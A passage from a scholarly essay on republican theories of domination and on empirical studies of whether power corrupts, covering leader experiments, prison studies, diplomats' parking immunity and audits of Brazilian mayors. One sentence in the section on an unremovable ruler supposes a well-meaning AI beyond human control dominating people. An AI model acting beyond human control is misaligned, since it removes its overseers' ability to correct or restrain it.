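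In his recent work, Pettit says that power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. On this view, Lovett's privileged group still dominates the others, who have no say in its rules. But hardly any citizen controls a modern state. If a fair share of control is enough to prevent domination, we need to know what is fair before we can say who dominates whom. But Pettit wanted domination to be a matter of fact that people with different moral views could recognise.

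Arnold and Harris prefer an account they find in Pettit's early work, on which power is arbitrary unless something forces its holders to track the interests of those subject to it. They consider someone living under Swedish law with no say in making it. If that law effectively protects her interests, she doesn't have to rely on the generosity of Swedish politicians. But people disagree about what their interests and the common good are, so someone will have to decide, and those who disagree with the decision will feel that they are living under another person's will.

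The accounts differ over some governments and agree about others.

| | Rules | Control | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly king with no constitution | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Ruling caste whose written privileges judges enforce | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Governor whom a foreign court will remove, under published rules, if he harms the inhabitants | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary |
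| Elected majority that lawfully neglects a minority | Not arbitrary | Disputed | Arbitrary |

The kindly king fails all three tests because each requires a constraint outside his own will. Even if he serves his subjects' interests perfectly, nothing forces him to. Plato's expert ruler would fail for the same reason.

### What a state would have to be like

A state that protects people from their employers and husbands has power over all of them. Pettit argues that the state will dominate its citizens unless they share control of it, even if its officials mean well. He distinguishes three powers that citizens need to take away from the state.

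A state may have the power to keep people inside its borders, which a constitutional right to leave can remove. It may also have the power to single people out. Against this he relies on the rule of law, and probably on dividing the government into parts that check each other. Even then, a state might impose any uniform laws it liked. To limit this, citizens must be able to choose their legislators and contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

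Citizens also need some way to respond if a government ignores all this, and Lovett and Pettit say they must be ready to resist it. If the government allowed elections only out of kindness, it could take away citizens' votes whenever it chose, just as a kindly master can take away his slave's free time.

People who share control of a state will still lose some arguments. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to a woman's house. Pettit's test is whether she has good reason to think this was just tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have made the same decision even if nobody in office had been hostile to her. The test is harder to apply to a minority that has lost every important vote for forty years, because each defeat might look like bad luck even if the whole series did not. Pettit says people must share control equally enough to pass the test, but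 he only sketches such a state to show that the idea is coherent. He doesn't claim that anyone knows how to build one.

### How much does an unlikely danger matter?

Many critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that Pettit makes too much of the bare possibility of interference. They think that what matters for freedom is how probable interference is. Let *p* be the chance that a powerful person will want to interfere with you, and *r* the chance that he will succeed if he does. The chance of interference is then *pr*. A kindly master might have a *p* of 0.001 and an *r* of 1. A spiteful neighbour might have a *p* of 0.5, but if the police and courts nearly always stop him, his *r* might be 0.002. In both cases *pr* is 0.001, so on the critics' view the master's slave and the neighbour's victim are equally free in this respect.

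Pettit distinguishes the slave from the neighbour's victim because the slave is safe only while his master stays kind, whereas the law protects the victim even from someone who hates her. Lovett and Pettit deny that this view ignores probability. They want institutions to make *r* as low as possible for every powerful person, however small *p* is.

One reason to care about *r* separately is that the slave may have to work to keep *p* low. He watches his master's moods, laughs at her jokes and doesn't mention his wages. A count of how often she interferes doesn't include any of this. But if she is so reliably kind that he can safely be rude to her, this reason no longer applies. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, strong enough to overpower everyone nearby, who keeps to himself and spends his time foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any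 less free.

Pettit's 2026 paper also distinguishes two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* a particular person to interfere with you, or merely possible *that* someone will one day gain the power to do so. The master's power is a present fact about her, like her height, whether or not she ever uses it. This distinction answers the charge that republicans worry about imaginary worlds, but it doesn't establish how much that power matters when *p* is tiny. Simpson suspects that the argument may end in a dispute over wording that neither side can win. "She will not interfere, but she could" makes the slave sound unfree, while "She could interfere, but she will not" makes him sound free.

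Some feminist philosophers raise a related objection about care. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and a parent could throw a child down the stairs. If the capacity to do harm is domination, loving parents dominate their children, and Pettit accepts that they would if there were no state. This doesn't commit him to taking children from their parents, because a law against child abuse makes abuse risky while leaving parents able to care for their children. When kind people hold power, the remedy is often to restrain them without taking the power away.

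### Simpson's three masters

According to a review of Eric MacGilvray's *Liberal Freedom*, the eighteenth-century English clergyman William Paley wanted to reject definitions of liberty that required something "unattainable in experience". Simpson tries to prove that republican freedom is unattainable even in principle.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. Suppose the first master wants to attack the slave, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to help. The slave depends on the goodwill of those two, since either could change her mind and join the attack. If all three were benevolent, two would have to change their minds to endanger him, but he would still live by their joint permission. If it doesn't matter how unlikely a single master is to turn on his slave, Simpson sees no reason why it should matter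 that two masters would have to.

The same is true of anyone with neighbours. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of one of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well where people of his caste were once lynched for doing so. He is strong, carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker. The other villagers now all despise the caste system, so he is in no danger. But only their moral convictions stop them from attacking him together, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as a restraint.

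Pettit might answer that people have no joint power until they join forces. Simpson thinks Pettit can't say this, because citizens can restrain their government only if they are able to rise up together, and they must have that ability before they do so. If people can have joint power before they organise, they also have the power to crush any individual. If they can't, they do not control the state, and the state dominates them all. Either way, nobody is free in Pettit's sense. Simpson concludes that people can be free while others have the power to interfere with them, but that this freedom depends partly on the others' civic virtue.

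Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her together, but only if each knew that the other wanted to and both knew of a plan, such as where to meet. Most pairs of strangers lack this knowledge and would run a risk by trying to get it. Customers in a whites-only café in the segregated American South had it. Each knew that the others would back him if he told a black man to leave, so together they dominated the man before anyone had spoken. Citizens of a healthy democracy similarly expect one another to support a protest against an abusive government, but they have no such understanding about attacking joggers.

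This reply defeats the claim that republican freedom is impossible, and it fits Weingast's finding that resistance depends on what each group expects of the others. But it requires large concessions. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could easily reach an understanding, so the slave may have good reason to fear them even if they do not yet dominate him. His freedom may then depend on whether two of them have had a short conversation. Would-be muggers also hesitate to seek accomplices because most people they might ask would be appalled. The jogger's freedom therefore still depends on her neighbours' decency, as Simpson said, though not on that alone.

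### Is the real complaint inferiority?

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have chosen the right examples but misread them. In his view, the slave's main complaint is that he ranks below another person. As Pettit summarises the book, someone can be your inferior because you have power over him, because you have more power than he does over other people and events, or because others give you more respect than they give him for no good reason. Such inequalities matter less, or not at all, if they are brief, limited in scope (such as a chess champion's superiority over the people she beats), easy to escape, or between people who are otherwise equals.

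An example from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt lends this some support. He imagines a Wild West where everyone is a perfect shot, whoever draws first kills the other, and there is no law or revenge. Everyone has arbitrary power over everyone else, yet nobody is anyone's master. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that if we call this domination, we can no longer say that domination makes people inferiors or prevents them from looking others in the eye. The concept would also explain poorly what is wrong with a benevolent despot. MacRae allows the definition to include arbitrary power, as long as it also includes unequal power.

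Kolodny thinks citizens can complain of being inferior to the officials who make a state's decisions. He thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to call a person inferior to a collective body, such as a state, but the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He lists several conditions that could prevent this inferiority, including that officials use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions and answer to citizens, and that all citizens have an equal opportunity to influence what officials do.

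### Pettit's answer

Pettit accepts that inferiority is an evil, but denies that it explains what is wrong with slavery better than domination does. A slave's most obvious grievance is that his master can do what she likes to him. His low rank follows once people know she has this power.

Pettit also argues that Kolodny's account lets goodwill cure inferiority too easily. As Pettit reads him, a stronger person subordinates a weaker one only if she uses her power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker person submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks Kolodny would have to say that the problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed and regretted his power. On this view, Nora could also solve it herself by defying him, and might be to blame if she didn't. Republicans would still want to change the marriage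 laws.

This is a fair challenge, but Pettit overstates it. By his own summary, any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, and submission includes feeling grateful that someone has not used their power. So Torvald's change of heart wouldn't end Nora's subordination if she remained grateful for it. Both of them would have to change, which is much harder while the law still treats her as his dependant.

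Pettit raises the same problem about the state. He finds it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions for officials are rules that a constitution forces on them or moral standards that they ought to meet. If they are only moral standards, officials can stop being their citizens' superiors by choosing to behave well, and citizens have to hope that they will.

He also finds Kolodny's idea of equal influence too weak. Kolodny's formal definition is that two citizens have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose 60 voters in a town of 100 always vote together against the other 40. By this definition, all 100 have equal influence, although the 40 never win. Kolodny acknowledges the assumption is unrealistic, and leaves open whether avoiding subordination requires equal influence at all.

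Kolodny builds on Simpson's objection, arguing that if the people can restrain the state, they can harm any individual by lifting that restraint and letting the state harm him. Pettit replies that a group can have the power to do one thing together without having the power to do the opposite. Citizens are more like lifeguards on a beach, who have plans for a few emergencies, than like a town council, which can make new plans for whatever arises. They have plans for voting and protesting but none for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't give them a way to attack cyclists jointly.

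The comparison works for the lone neighbour, but less well for a large and unpopular minority. A political party can supply the missing plan by promising to abolish the minority's protections, and an election then gives its supporters a way to carry it out. Pettit would say that constitutional limits should block this, but on his account the people uphold those limits. In a footnote, he grants that a people might come to use its democratic plans outside the constitution to persecute somebody. He calls this a possible power, not an actual one, and says it should worry us only as far as it is probable. His liberal critics say something close to this about the kindly master.

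### A good ruler whom nobody can remove

A queen might govern wisely and kindly, but hold office for life and answer to no court or parliament. People who care only about the risk of interference should object to her less as the evidence of her good character grows. Pettit would say that she still dominates her subjects, however strong that evidence is and even if she promises to rule well. On his view, she could free them only by giving other people powers over her that she could not take back.

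These powers need not include the power to remove her. On Lovett's earlier account, it would be enough if courts reliably held her to public rules, as they might hold a judge with life tenure. Pettit would also want her subjects to have a say in making the rules. On Kolodny's theory, she could do more by herself, such as living under her own laws and declining the privileges of rank. But she would still be unaccountable and very hard to escape, and he counts both against her. His complaint also applies only to human superiors, so a well-meaning AI beyond human control could dominate people in Pettit's sense without making them its inferiors in Kolodny's.

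Even if the queen wrongs her subjects by ruling without restraint, it may not follow that they should restrain her. In the earlier example, restraint lowered the value of a good ruler from 10 to 6. If everyone is certain that the queen is good, restraint is worthwhile only if her subjects' lack of freedom is an evil of more than 4. The theory doesn't specify how great an evil it is. Many people would refuse to become a kindly master's slave for twice their present income, so they presumably think it is a great one, though fewer would refuse if their children were starving.

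## Does power change the person who holds it?

Pettit's subjects could be certain that their queen was good, but real subjects would also need to know that she would stay good after years on the throne. She might not if, as Lord Acton remarked, power tends to corrupt. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested Acton's idea by giving some people power over others and watching how they use it.

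### Change, selection and disclosure

Power may have changed a mayor who takes bribes, if she was honest when she took office and lost her scruples there. Selection may instead explain her corruption, if she was always dishonest and ran for mayor because of what she could steal. Or power may only have revealed what she was already like, if nobody had offered her bribes in her previous job as a librarian.

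These explanations call for different remedies. Better screening would help if dishonest people are drawn to office. If power reveals character, voters need to know how candidates behave under temptation, and reducing the temptations officials face also helps. But if power changes people, even perfect screening will not keep a government honest for long.

Comparing powerful people with everyone else can't show whether power changed them. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes a German study in which Blickle and colleagues found that 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers. Narcissists may push harder for promotion, promotion may make people narcissistic, or narcissists in high posts may be more willing to break the law.

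Experimenters can rule out selection effects by assigning power at random. It is harder to tell whether power changes people or only reveals their character, because power usually also brings larger temptations and less risk of getting caught. If power changes an official for the worse, she becomes less averse to doing wrong, whereas if it only reveals her character, she is as averse as before and only the temptation or the risk is different.

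Suppose the smallest sum that each of a hundred people would steal is spread evenly from $0 to $100. If they can take $30 without any risk, about 30 of them will, and if they can take $60, about 60 will. The number of thieves doubles, although nobody's character has changed. A fair test of whether power changes people therefore has to offer the same temptation to those with and without it. It also helps to know what they were like beforehand, because power should widen the gap between decent and selfish people if it only reveals character, but should make decent people worse too if it corrupts.

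### Dividing money with followers

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave some students real power over other students' pay. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say.

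Some leaders had one follower and others had three. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced the followers' total by 180. Both selfish options left the group with fewer points in total.

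Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated the task with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table gives the share of leaders who chose a selfish option. The figures for the Swiss experiment are estimates from a statistical model.

| | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
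| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the Swiss experiment, extra followers and an extra option each made leaders more selfish. In the replication, only the extra option did. But its effect on self-interest was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back fourteen leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

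The two kinds of power also changed the choice the leaders faced. A leader with one follower had to take 60 points from that person to gain 50, while a leader with three followers took only 20 from each. Someone who would refuse to take 60 points from one person may be willing to take 20 from each of three, without having become any less scrupulous. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that leaders who steal public money also take only a little from each citizen.

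The fourth option tripled the most that a leader could gain. Whether this tests for a change in character depends on how guilt works. The Swiss team assumed that leaders suffer for every point they take beyond what others accept as fair, and that power dulls this feeling. In a simplified version of their model, a leader who takes *x* points too many gains *x* and suffers guilt worth *γx*, so he takes them only if *γ* is less than 1, whatever the size of *x*. On this assumption, a larger prize would not tempt a leader who would refuse a smaller one, so an increase in selfish choices means that power has lowered *γ*. But if taking anything unfairly makes a leader feel like a thief, and this feeling is as bad as losing 100 points however much he takes, he will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in character.

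Giurge's team did find one sign that power alters how people think. After learning how many followers they had, but before dividing the money, the leaders took a standard test of moral reasoning. Its dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, offered them no money. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to justice and the common good, scoring about 6.6 points lower on a scale where the average was 39. But they did not then take more from their followers than other leaders did.

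### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the participants what a responsible leader would choose. Only 3 per cent named the selfish option, and the experimenters announced this result to everyone. Then 168 leaders made five decisions in each of three stages, all starting with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third they also got the chance to take the largest prize. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

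Most leaders had said in the poll that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among these leaders, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it during the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. So even among those with little power, more than half broke their own standard at least once.

The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 per cent. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. Most of the increase came with the larger prize. The first increase, when leaders gained only followers, was of borderline statistical significance. The researchers describe this as corruption growing over time, but they raised the leaders' power at each stage, so the results can't show whether a fixed amount of power would gradually have made people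 worse.

The researchers also measured personality and hormones. Extra power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them once they had more power. If power only revealed character, we might expect honest and dishonest leaders to behave more differently as they gained power. The result is therefore some evidence that power changes people, though an experiment with 168 leaders could easily miss a moderate difference between the two groups.

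### Does a moral self-image help?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision and the others less aware.

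Christopher Shea's *Why Power Corrupts* (2012), in *Smithsonian* magazine, describes an experiment in which some participants wrote about a time they felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if people took too many, the pool would run out and nobody could win. Participants who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5.

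Remembering power doesn't give anyone more to steal, so this experiment held temptation constant, unlike the Swiss one. Its result fits disclosure well. But writing an essay about feeling powerful is a weak substitute for having power, and a two-point difference in a lottery game does very little harm to a selfish person's victims.

In other experiments, too, the effect of power depended on people's prior leanings. In one by van Dijk and De Cremer, described in Nautilus, Dutch students could take tokens from a pool of 400, and whatever remained doubled in value and was shared equally among the group. Competitive and individualistic students took more if they were told they were their group's leader, but cooperative students did not. *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2010) reports two experiments and a survey in which power by itself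 did not make leaders selfish, but affected how far they followed their own beliefs and how far they followed outside cues.

These results would be hard to use to choose a ruler who could be exempt from restraint, because the psychologists measured moral identity by asking people about themselves. A candidate for high office has much more reason to lie about this than a student in a laboratory. Shun also had reason to lie, since he knew that the ruler was testing him.

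Accountability may matter as well as character. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) compared leaders who had to account for their actions with leaders who did not. Powerful leaders were less self-serving when they were accountable, and accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. This suggests that the powerful leaders still cared what other people would think or do. It does not show that they had kept their scruples, since a person without any may still behave well when they expect to have to explain their actions.

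### Why would power have these effects?

Much of this research draws on a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson set out in *Power, approach, and inhibition* (2003). They start from the idea that people have one motivational system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. Power activates the first system because it gives people more resources and leaves fewer others able to interfere with them. Powerful people become more cheerful, notice opportunities, rely on quick judgements and act on impulse. People without power depend on others, so they watch for danger and hold back.

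The theory is compatible with power changing people and with power revealing what they were already like. If power weakens inhibition, a generous person may give more freely and a greedy one may take more. But the theory also predicts that powerful people will tend to see others as a means to their own ends, which would make even a considerate person worse. A popular illustration of the theory is an experiment, described in an unpublished manuscript by Ward and Keltner, in which a student in charge of two others was more likely to take an extra biscuit and to eat it messily.

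*From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) reported three experiments on whether power makes people act. Participants with power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. People prompted to think of power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. In a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, thinking of power also led people to act, whether the action helped the group or harmed it.

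Many later researchers also asked people to recall having power or being under someone else's. The method is cheap, but Sturm and Antonakis point out in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, that participants who have just written an essay about being powerful can often guess what the experimenter expects and may act accordingly. Another problem is that a difference between people who recall power and people who recall powerlessness may come entirely from the second group feeling cowed.

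Some of the findings have not held up. Galinsky and other researchers claimed that people become worse at seeing things from another person's point of view after recalling a time when they had power. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment and nine others with about 3,000 participants, mostly students at twenty universities. It found no such effect in this much larger sample.

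Research on "power posing", which used expansive postures to try to make people feel powerful, also had replication problems. The original 2010 experiment, with 42 participants, reported higher testosterone, lower stress hormones and more willingness to take risks. *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill et al., 2015) reports a repeat of the experiment with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or willingness to take risks.

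These failures concern perspective-taking and posture, so they don't directly refute the experiments on selfishness. But they are a good reason to give more weight to experiments in which leaders had real control over other people's money. The results of those experiments are harder to explain as a response to hints from the experimenter, and in the second Swiss experiment the announced poll pushed leaders towards behaving well.

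### The prison experiments

The most famous experiment on whether power changes people is poor evidence that it does. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly divided young male volunteers into guards and prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards were humiliating the prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo and his colleagues concluded that being guards had made normal young men cruel without anyone telling them to be.

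For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), the French researcher Thibault Le Texier studied the experiment's archive and interviewed fifteen of the participants. He reports that the guards received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects too, so they could easily think their job was to help the researchers produce results. Zimbardo's team had also borrowed much of the prison regime from a project that students in one of his classes had run three months earlier.

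Even by Zimbardo's account, only about a third of the guards behaved cruelly. The others had the same uniforms and power, which suggests that the role alone was not enough to make people cruel.

*Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006) describes another mock prison, which the British psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran in 2001 with the BBC, which broadcast it the following year. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and could not agree on how to use it. The prisoners united against them, and on the sixth day the guards' regime collapsed. Both sides then set up a commune, but it soon struggled, and some of its members began planning a harsher regime with themselves in charge. The researchers ended the study after eight days. They concluded that people do not automatically become tyrannical when they get a powerful role, and that it matters whether they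 identify with a group that wants to rule that way.

Zimbardo objected that men who knew they were on television would not behave like real guards. The objection has some merit, because an audience of millions is a strong form of accountability. But we can learn little about power in general from either study, because each had only one prison, and a single forceful personality could have changed the whole outcome.

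### From the laboratory to public office

Leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned an average of about $16 in roughly fifteen minutes, with no risk of getting caught. Real officials may spend decades among people who flatter them and depend on their favour, which could change them in ways no laboratory can reproduce. But they also have colleagues, professional standards and reputations, which may keep them more honest than a student making one anonymous decision. The experiments could therefore understate or exaggerate power's effect. They show most clearly that many ordinary people will take money unfairly when it is safe, even after saying that a responsible person would not.

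An article in the Star Tribune uses biography to argue that power exposed Richard Nixon's character rather than corrupting it, because as a young lawyer he had already admitted to acting without his client's authority. It contrasts him with Abraham Lincoln, who once withdrew from a Senate race to keep a corrupt candidate from winning. Such stories are easy to find afterwards, but many young lawyers cut corners, and we never learn what most of them would have done as president.

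Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016) reports Keltner's view that considerate people are more likely than bullies to gain power, at least where others can choose who gets it, but become more self-centred once they have it. If he is right, people chosen for being considerate can still behave badly in office.

Selection may also differ between countries. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, paid students in Bangalore according to the dice rolls they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high rolls were more likely to want a government job. Barfort and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse in Denmark, where more honest students preferred public service. Danish government jobs offer fewer chances to take bribes, which probably makes them less attractive to people who want bribes.

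Researchers can estimate the effect of holding office by comparing politicians who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost. The two groups should be much alike beforehand, because luck plays a large part in a close race. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, made this comparison using Indian candidates' mandatory financial disclosures. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of the runners-up, and most of the difference came from politicians who became ministers.

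Eggers and Hainmueller (2009), in *MPs for Sale?*, estimated that serving in Parliament almost doubled the wealth that British Conservatives left at death, but found no clear gain for Labour members. They attributed much of the Conservatives' gain to legal, well-paid outside work. Both studies show that office can make people richer, but a politician may profit from new opportunities without any change in character, as the Swiss leaders may have done.

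*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), by Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, comes closer to testing for such a change. They recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play the same games for money, so both groups faced the same temptations. The politicians who had held office were more likely to return favours. Office, or perhaps the experience of losing, apparently changed how these politicians treated others, though not simply for the worse. A politician who returns favours may work harder for the constituents who supported him, but may also repay a businessman who gave him a bribe.

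## What do officials do when restraint is added or removed?

The Zambian politicians were playing games for a researcher's money. To learn how restraint affects officials in their ordinary work, we need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to how they were behaving. Such cases are rare because governments tend to tighten the rules after a scandal and relax them for people they trust. A few studies examine cases that come close, in which a treaty, a term limit, a lottery or a death determined which officials faced restraint.

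### Diplomats with free parking

Glaucon thought it absurd for a guardian to need a guard, but earlier in the *Republic* he plays devil's advocate and argues the opposite. He tells of a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible, and says that nobody with such a ring would resist stealing. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could park illegally with similar impunity. The police could ticket their cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. In about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or the entrance to a business.

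Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the parking records of diplomats from 149 countries. Immunity reduced the expected penalty (*pL* in the earlier inequality) to zero for all of them, so a diplomat who couldn't find a legal space nearby had little except her own scruples to stop her from parking illegally. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for some of the countries, before and after the city gained a way to punish offenders.

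| Home country | Before November 2002 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries that experts rate as more corrupt tended to leave more tickets unpaid. An improvement in rating from Nigeria's level to Norway's is associated with about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets. National income does not explain this, and the pattern also holds for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats were likely to be on official business. But there are large exceptions, including Kuwait, which had the worst record despite being rated less corrupt than the average country, and Colombia and Ecuador, which had no unpaid tickets despite their poor ratings.

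Fisman and Miguel doubt that fear of trouble at home explains much about why some diplomats behaved well. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the problem in general. They also found no sign that offenders from countries with little corruption had to leave New York early.

In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The average country's diplomats had been leaving about 196 tickets unpaid a year, and afterwards they left fewer than four, a fall of 98 per cent. The fall is still more than 96 per cent when paid tickets are included, so diplomats had not simply started paying. Part of the fall came before the new penalty, after the attacks of September 2001, and there was no comparison group of diplomats who kept full immunity. But the second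 drop was very steep and coincided with the penalty.

Both culture and enforcement affected how diplomats parked. Simple economic models of crime predict that diplomats from every country would park illegally while they could do so without penalty, but some didn't. Some people, then, can have Glaucon's ring and not use it, at least where parking is concerned. Enforcement still mattered, because the threat to remove their plates brought the Kuwaitis close to the Norwegians' record, and it did the Norwegians no harm.

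Diplomats also committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a low base, and nearly all of it came before the crackdown. Exemption may therefore weaken good habits. However, the difference in this rise between diplomats from clean and corrupt countries is no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compare each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

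Parking is a small matter, and someone who ignores a ticket might still refuse a bribe. The diplomats in New York also differed from an absolute monarch because the city and the State Department had power over them and could penalize them by taking away their number plates.

### Mayors who cannot run again

Brazilian mayors control large sums that the federal government sends them for schools, clinics and roads. Since a constitutional change in 1997, they have been able to serve two consecutive terms but not three. A mayor in his second term therefore has little to fear from voters, unlike a first-term mayor, who can run again and lose. In 2003, the federal government began using a public lottery to choose towns to audit, and it sent ten to fifteen auditors to each.

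*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the reports to compare 270 towns under first-term mayors, who could run again, with 206 under second-term mayors, who could not. The frauds were often crude. In Itapetinga, the town announced school lunch contracts an hour before bidding closed, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time. Auditors linked 5.5 per cent of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. After adjustment for differences between the towns and the mayors, first-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less than second-term mayors.

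Ferraz and Finan explain the difference with a simple model. A corrupt mayor can take *r* now and lose the next election, or behave well and win another term. He behaves if

*r* ≤ δ(μ + *E*),

where μ is what he expects to steal in the second term, *E* is how much he enjoys being mayor, and δ is the weight he gives to the future. If μ is 100, *E* is 60 and δ is 0.9, he will pass up any theft worth less than 144. Once voters have re-elected him, he has no reason to pass up anything. Elections may therefore partly postpone corruption, since the prospect of stealing later is one of the things that keeps him honest now.

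The main weakness of this study is that the lottery determined which towns faced an audit, but not which mayors could run again. Second-term mayors have already won re-election, so they may be more skilled than first-term mayors, including at stealing, and they have had longer to learn how to do it. Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won in 2000 with towns where the sitting mayor narrowly lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The gap remained in both comparisons, and when they compared mayors with equal political experience, though they could not entirely rule out learning as an explanation.

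The threat of losing office restrained only some kinds of misconduct. First-term mayors were no better than mayors who could not run again at avoiding failures that voters seldom notice, such as storing medicines badly. The threat reduced corruption by 9 percentage points in towns without local media, but made little difference in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. One restraint can apparently substitute for another, since a mayor who cannot run again may still fear a reporter or a prison sentence.

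### What an audit leaves behind

The lottery sometimes drew the same town more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns that had been audited before with towns having their first audit, within the same state and round. Chance decided which towns were in each group, so this comparison is much closer to a true experiment than the comparison of mayors. Towns with an earlier audit had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption, but just as much ordinary mismanagement.

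Eight per cent is a small improvement in a country where auditors' reports, in one sample, found that 30 per cent of the money had gone missing. But the study measures only what a mayor learns from going through an audit, or from a predecessor's audit. It doesn't compare audits with no audits, because every town in it could expect to face the lottery again. News of audits also reached towns that had not yet had one. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent, while in places without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect. Avis and colleagues repeat a blogger's story that one mayor left in a small plane when the radio reported the arrest of a mayor in a nearby town.

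The first Brazilian study explains mayors' behaviour by their fear of voters, and the second mostly by their fear of legal penalties. The second study's statistical model attributes 72 per cent of the improvement to fear of those penalties, and second-term mayors responded to past audits about as much as first-term mayors did. Audits also made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, about 20 per cent more likely. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial role for voters, who may have replaced some of the worst mayors. The two explanations are compatible, since first-term mayors can fear both voters and the courts, and second-term mayors can still fear the courts.

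Avis and colleagues summarise audit studies from elsewhere that had similar results but suggest that the details of the audits matter. In Indonesia, about 24 per cent of the reported spending on village projects was missing, and telling villages that an audit was certain reduced this by 8 percentage points. In Puerto Rico, audits published just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement later faded. Brazilian mayors found it harder than Puerto Rican mayors to predict when auditors would come.

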